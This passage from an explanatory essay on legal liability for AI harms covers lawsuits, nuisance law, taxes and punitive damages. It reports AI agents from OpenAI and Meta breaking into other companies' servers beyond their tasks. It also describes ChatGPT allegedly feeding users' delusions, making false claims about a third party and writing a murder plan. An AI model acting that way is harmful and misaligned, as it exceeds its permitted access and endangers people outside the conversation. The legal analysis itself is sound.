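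A duty to Adams is also uncertain, because courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, ruling that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The Lyons suit accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence, which suggests a comparison with therapists. But a therapist sees a few dozen patients and can judge a threat personally, while an operator would have to detect threats automatically among hundreds of millions of users. The operator might then report many people who are only angry.

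### The rulings so far

The early 2026 orders settled where and when the two cases could proceed. On 3 February, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge joined the Adams suit with 11 others and paused all 12, including arguments over whether the complaints were legally sound, until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination and Adams's estate opposed it. The lawyers who requested it described eight of the cases as concerning consumers injured or killed through using ChatGPT, so a claim by someone who wasn't a consumer will proceed alongside cases about users.

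In the federal case, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit or pause it until the state court had finished. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the company accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favourable court and trying to recover damages twice for the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, for reasons given in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

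As quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether the design encouraged harm to Adams was "not necessarily" the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and it may have known about one of these risks and not the other. If so, internal tests that looked only at users' mental health could help prove the son's case but leave a gap in the mother's. The operator's failure to test for harm to outsiders could then help its defence, unless the court finds that it should have tested for it.

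OpenAI has set out its main defences in other cases, brought by survivors and victims' families over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. They say that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information for a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November the company was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

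The defence about factual information fits the Adams case poorly, because her estate complains that the chatbot made false statements about her. That is closer to the behaviour that a reward for user approval would encourage. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit with both elements. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a plan for killing him, and that OpenAI put engagement before safety.

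Courts can act faster when the harm has not yet happened. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer says it refused to act for months. She could ask for this order only because she knew he was using ChatGPT.

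### When an agent breaks in

Hugging Face could have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, against a person who broke into its servers as OpenAI's agents did. The law applies only if the defendant gained access intentionally. The Indian Express reports that, according to several law firms, no court has decided whose intent counts when a program causes the intrusion. The agents' written reasoning shows what they were looking for, but no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted the attack.

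In August, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the same law against Perplexity, whose agents had entered private customer accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on an agent that strays from its task.

To prove negligence, the owner has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable break-in, not that it intended one. Each incident that a company discloses makes the next one easier to foresee. However, many US states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could exclude much of the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing passwords.

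California's AB 316 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from blaming the technology in its defence. The company may still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility. Meta, for instance, attributed a break-in by one of its models to a testing contractor that had misconfigured the model's internet access. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, would help owners most if it did not require them to prove intent or carelessness.

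The best-known incident may never lead to a court ruling, because Hugging Face's chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue. Companies in the same industry often need each other as customers and partners, so a lawsuit can hurt even the company that wins it.

### Contracts that move the bill

AI suppliers' contracts commonly make business customers responsible for how the system is used, and sometimes require them to cover the supplier's legal costs. These contracts can't take away the rights of someone who never signed them, so an injured outsider may still sue the supplier, which then seeks the money from its customer.

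Making the customer liable weakens the supplier's reason to be careful if the customer doesn't know about the risk. Suppose each copy of an agent causes an expected $100 of harm to outsiders, and the supplier could prevent it for $20. A liable customer who understands the risk will pay $100 less for the agent, so the supplier still gains by spending the $20. A customer who doesn't know about the risk will pay full price, so the supplier can save the $20 while the harm continues. This second case is a real concern because the supplier usually knows far more than the customer about its model's failures. If the customer is a small firm that goes bankrupt, the victim may also have to make a new claim against the supplier.

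The EU's new Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using contracts to escape liability to an injured person. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and defines software, including AI, as a product. American courts are still debating whether software is one. Anyone injured can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

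The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. A European in Adams's position would therefore have a clearer route to compensation. Hugging Face could not claim, because only individuals can, and because the directive covers destroyed data but not copied data. An operator could also argue that an unreleased model was never put on the market. A resident who loses sleep to traffic will seldom have a qualifying injury, and higher rent doesn't count as damage.

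### Algorithmic nuisance

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017) that some of these harms should be treated under nuisance law, which covers smoke, noise and smells. He describes an algorithmic nuisance as a socially unjustified use of computing power that shifts burdens onto innocent people. His main concern was companies that score and classify people. One firm's judgement affects how others treat the same person, and the disadvantages accumulate.

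Balkin chose nuisance law partly because an algorithm has no intentions to examine. A court would ask how much the activity harms others and whether its benefits justify that harm, without having to find intent or a defect. This test suits harms that consist of many small effects. A city could also bring a public nuisance claim for all its residents, so a household that lost $100 would not have to sue on its own.

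Even when an operator is careful, it matters whether the law applies negligence or charges for all harm. In the two-road example, a careful operator sends 30% of drivers down the side street. Under negligence it would owe nothing, and the residents would bear the remaining 2.4 minutes of harm per driver. If it had to pay for all harm, it would choose the same share but compensate the residents. It would also pay more if faster journeys attracted another hundred drivers, whereas under negligence it would owe nothing for the extra harm.

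Under nuisance law, a court can let a harmful but worthwhile activity continue if its operator compensates the people it harms. In 1970 New York's highest court let a cement plant keep operating, provided it paid its neighbours for the permanent damage from its dust, which a lower court had put at $185,000. More than $45 million had been invested in the plant. A judge could similarly let a navigation app keep sending drivers down a street as a shortcut if the app's operator paid the residents.

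It is hard to decide what counts as unjustified. Some courts already think public nuisance claims have gone too far. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids, because it did not want judges to make policy for a whole industry. Drivers who follow an app down a side street are also using a public road lawfully. A town would probably do better with a claim about specific streets and hours than with one against navigation apps in general.

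### What a tax can reach

A tax can work even when victims don't know about the harm or can't afford a lawyer. Faivre and Cen examine whether governments could use taxes to correct AI's harms, redistribute its gains and costs, and pay for oversight. They point out that tax offices already have auditors and records, and that the US Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws effectively need more votes.

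Their clearest case is the cost that data centres impose on nearby households, and they compare three things a government could tax. A charge on tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) would miss the electricity used to train models. A charge on rented computing power would cover training, but companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. A charge on the electricity and water that a data centre uses would avoid both problems. The data centre's owner might pass the charge on to customers, but the higher prices would discourage use.

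Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio instead requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 pays for 85, so other customers pay for 15 unused megawatts instead of 50.

A tax changes behaviour only if the operator can lower its bill by doing less harm. Suppose one version of a product earns $100 million and harms outsiders, while another earns $90 million and harms nobody. A 10% tax on profits leaves $90 million from the first and $81 million from the second, so the company still chooses the harmful version. A charge of more than $10 million for the harm would make the harmless version more profitable. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that taxes on unusually high profits don't charge for particular harms,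 and recommend them mainly to raise money. A tax on tokens wouldn't protect the sister in the quarrel either, because a reply that blames her can be just as long as one that considers her side.

The tax revenue doesn't automatically reach the people harmed unless the law reserves it for them. Faivre and Cen also expect large companies to lobby for exemptions and to move computing to places with lower taxes. Their paper surveys possible designs. It doesn't calculate tax rates, estimate how much harm a tax would prevent, or take a position on which tax is best.

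### Which harms someone can measure

To charge an operator for harm, officials need a unit they can count and a rough idea of how much harm each unit does. The table shows whether each of the harms discussed so far meets these two conditions.

| Harm | What an official could count | Suitability for a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on local electricity and water | Kilowatt-hours and litres, from existing meters | Good, with rates that vary by place |
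| Traffic sent through side streets | Extra cars on listed streets | Possible if the operator shares routes or test dates |
| Coordinated rents | The overcharge, which economists dispute | Poor, because taxing lettings would reduce them further |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Known incidents | Poor, since a tax would reward operators who find fewer; damages fit better |
| One-sided advice about an absent person | Nothing reliable yet | Poor |
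| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Some individual cases | Poor, and perhaps wrong in principle |

Faivre and Cen object to the last row. A company that pays a set price for each violation may conclude it has bought the right to commit it. They doubt that any price is appropriate for such harms, and a prohibition would express the law's position better.

Even with good meters, the same unit can do different amounts of harm in different places. A litre of water matters more in a dry region, and Faivre and Cen warn that a uniform tax will misprice it. To see how much this matters in the two-road model, suppose each car does 2 minutes of harm on one street and 14 on another, but the city charges 8 minutes' worth on both. Each street has its own highway and 1,000 drivers, and the operator minimises its drivers' time plus the charge.

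| Harm per car, in minutes | Loss per driver with no charge | Loss per driver with a charge of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 14 | 2.45 | 0.45 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.45 |

The losses are measured in minutes, relative to the best possible outcome on each street. The uniform charge makes things worse on the first street, where it keeps out drivers who do little harm, but it still removes almost two thirds of the average loss. A city that can sort its streets into even two groups would reduce the loss further, so it doesn't have to wait for an exact figure for every road.

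### Harm larger than the company

Neither a tax on everyday use nor ordinary damages deals well with disasters. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the part of a loss above that amount gives it little financial reason to take more care. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been much larger.

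Suppose an operator's agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the operator could pay at most $100 billion. The $900 billion it couldn't pay amounts to an expected $90 million a year. If the same weakness also leads to about nine smaller break-ins a year, courts could add $10 million to the damages for each one. The operator would then pay for the risk while it still had the money, and would save $90 million a year by removing the weakness.

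If each small break-in did $1 million of actual harm, the punitive award would be ten times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation will seldom be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law.

The calculation depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000, which nobody can measure. An expert who thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 would put the extra award at $1 million, and each side in a trial could find an expert whose estimate helped its case. The method also does nothing about a disaster that happens without smaller incidents first. Legislators could require operators to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a financial reason to inspect the safeguards. But no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss,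 so for risks of that size, a rule against running the system until it is safe would protect outsiders better than making the operator pay afterwards.
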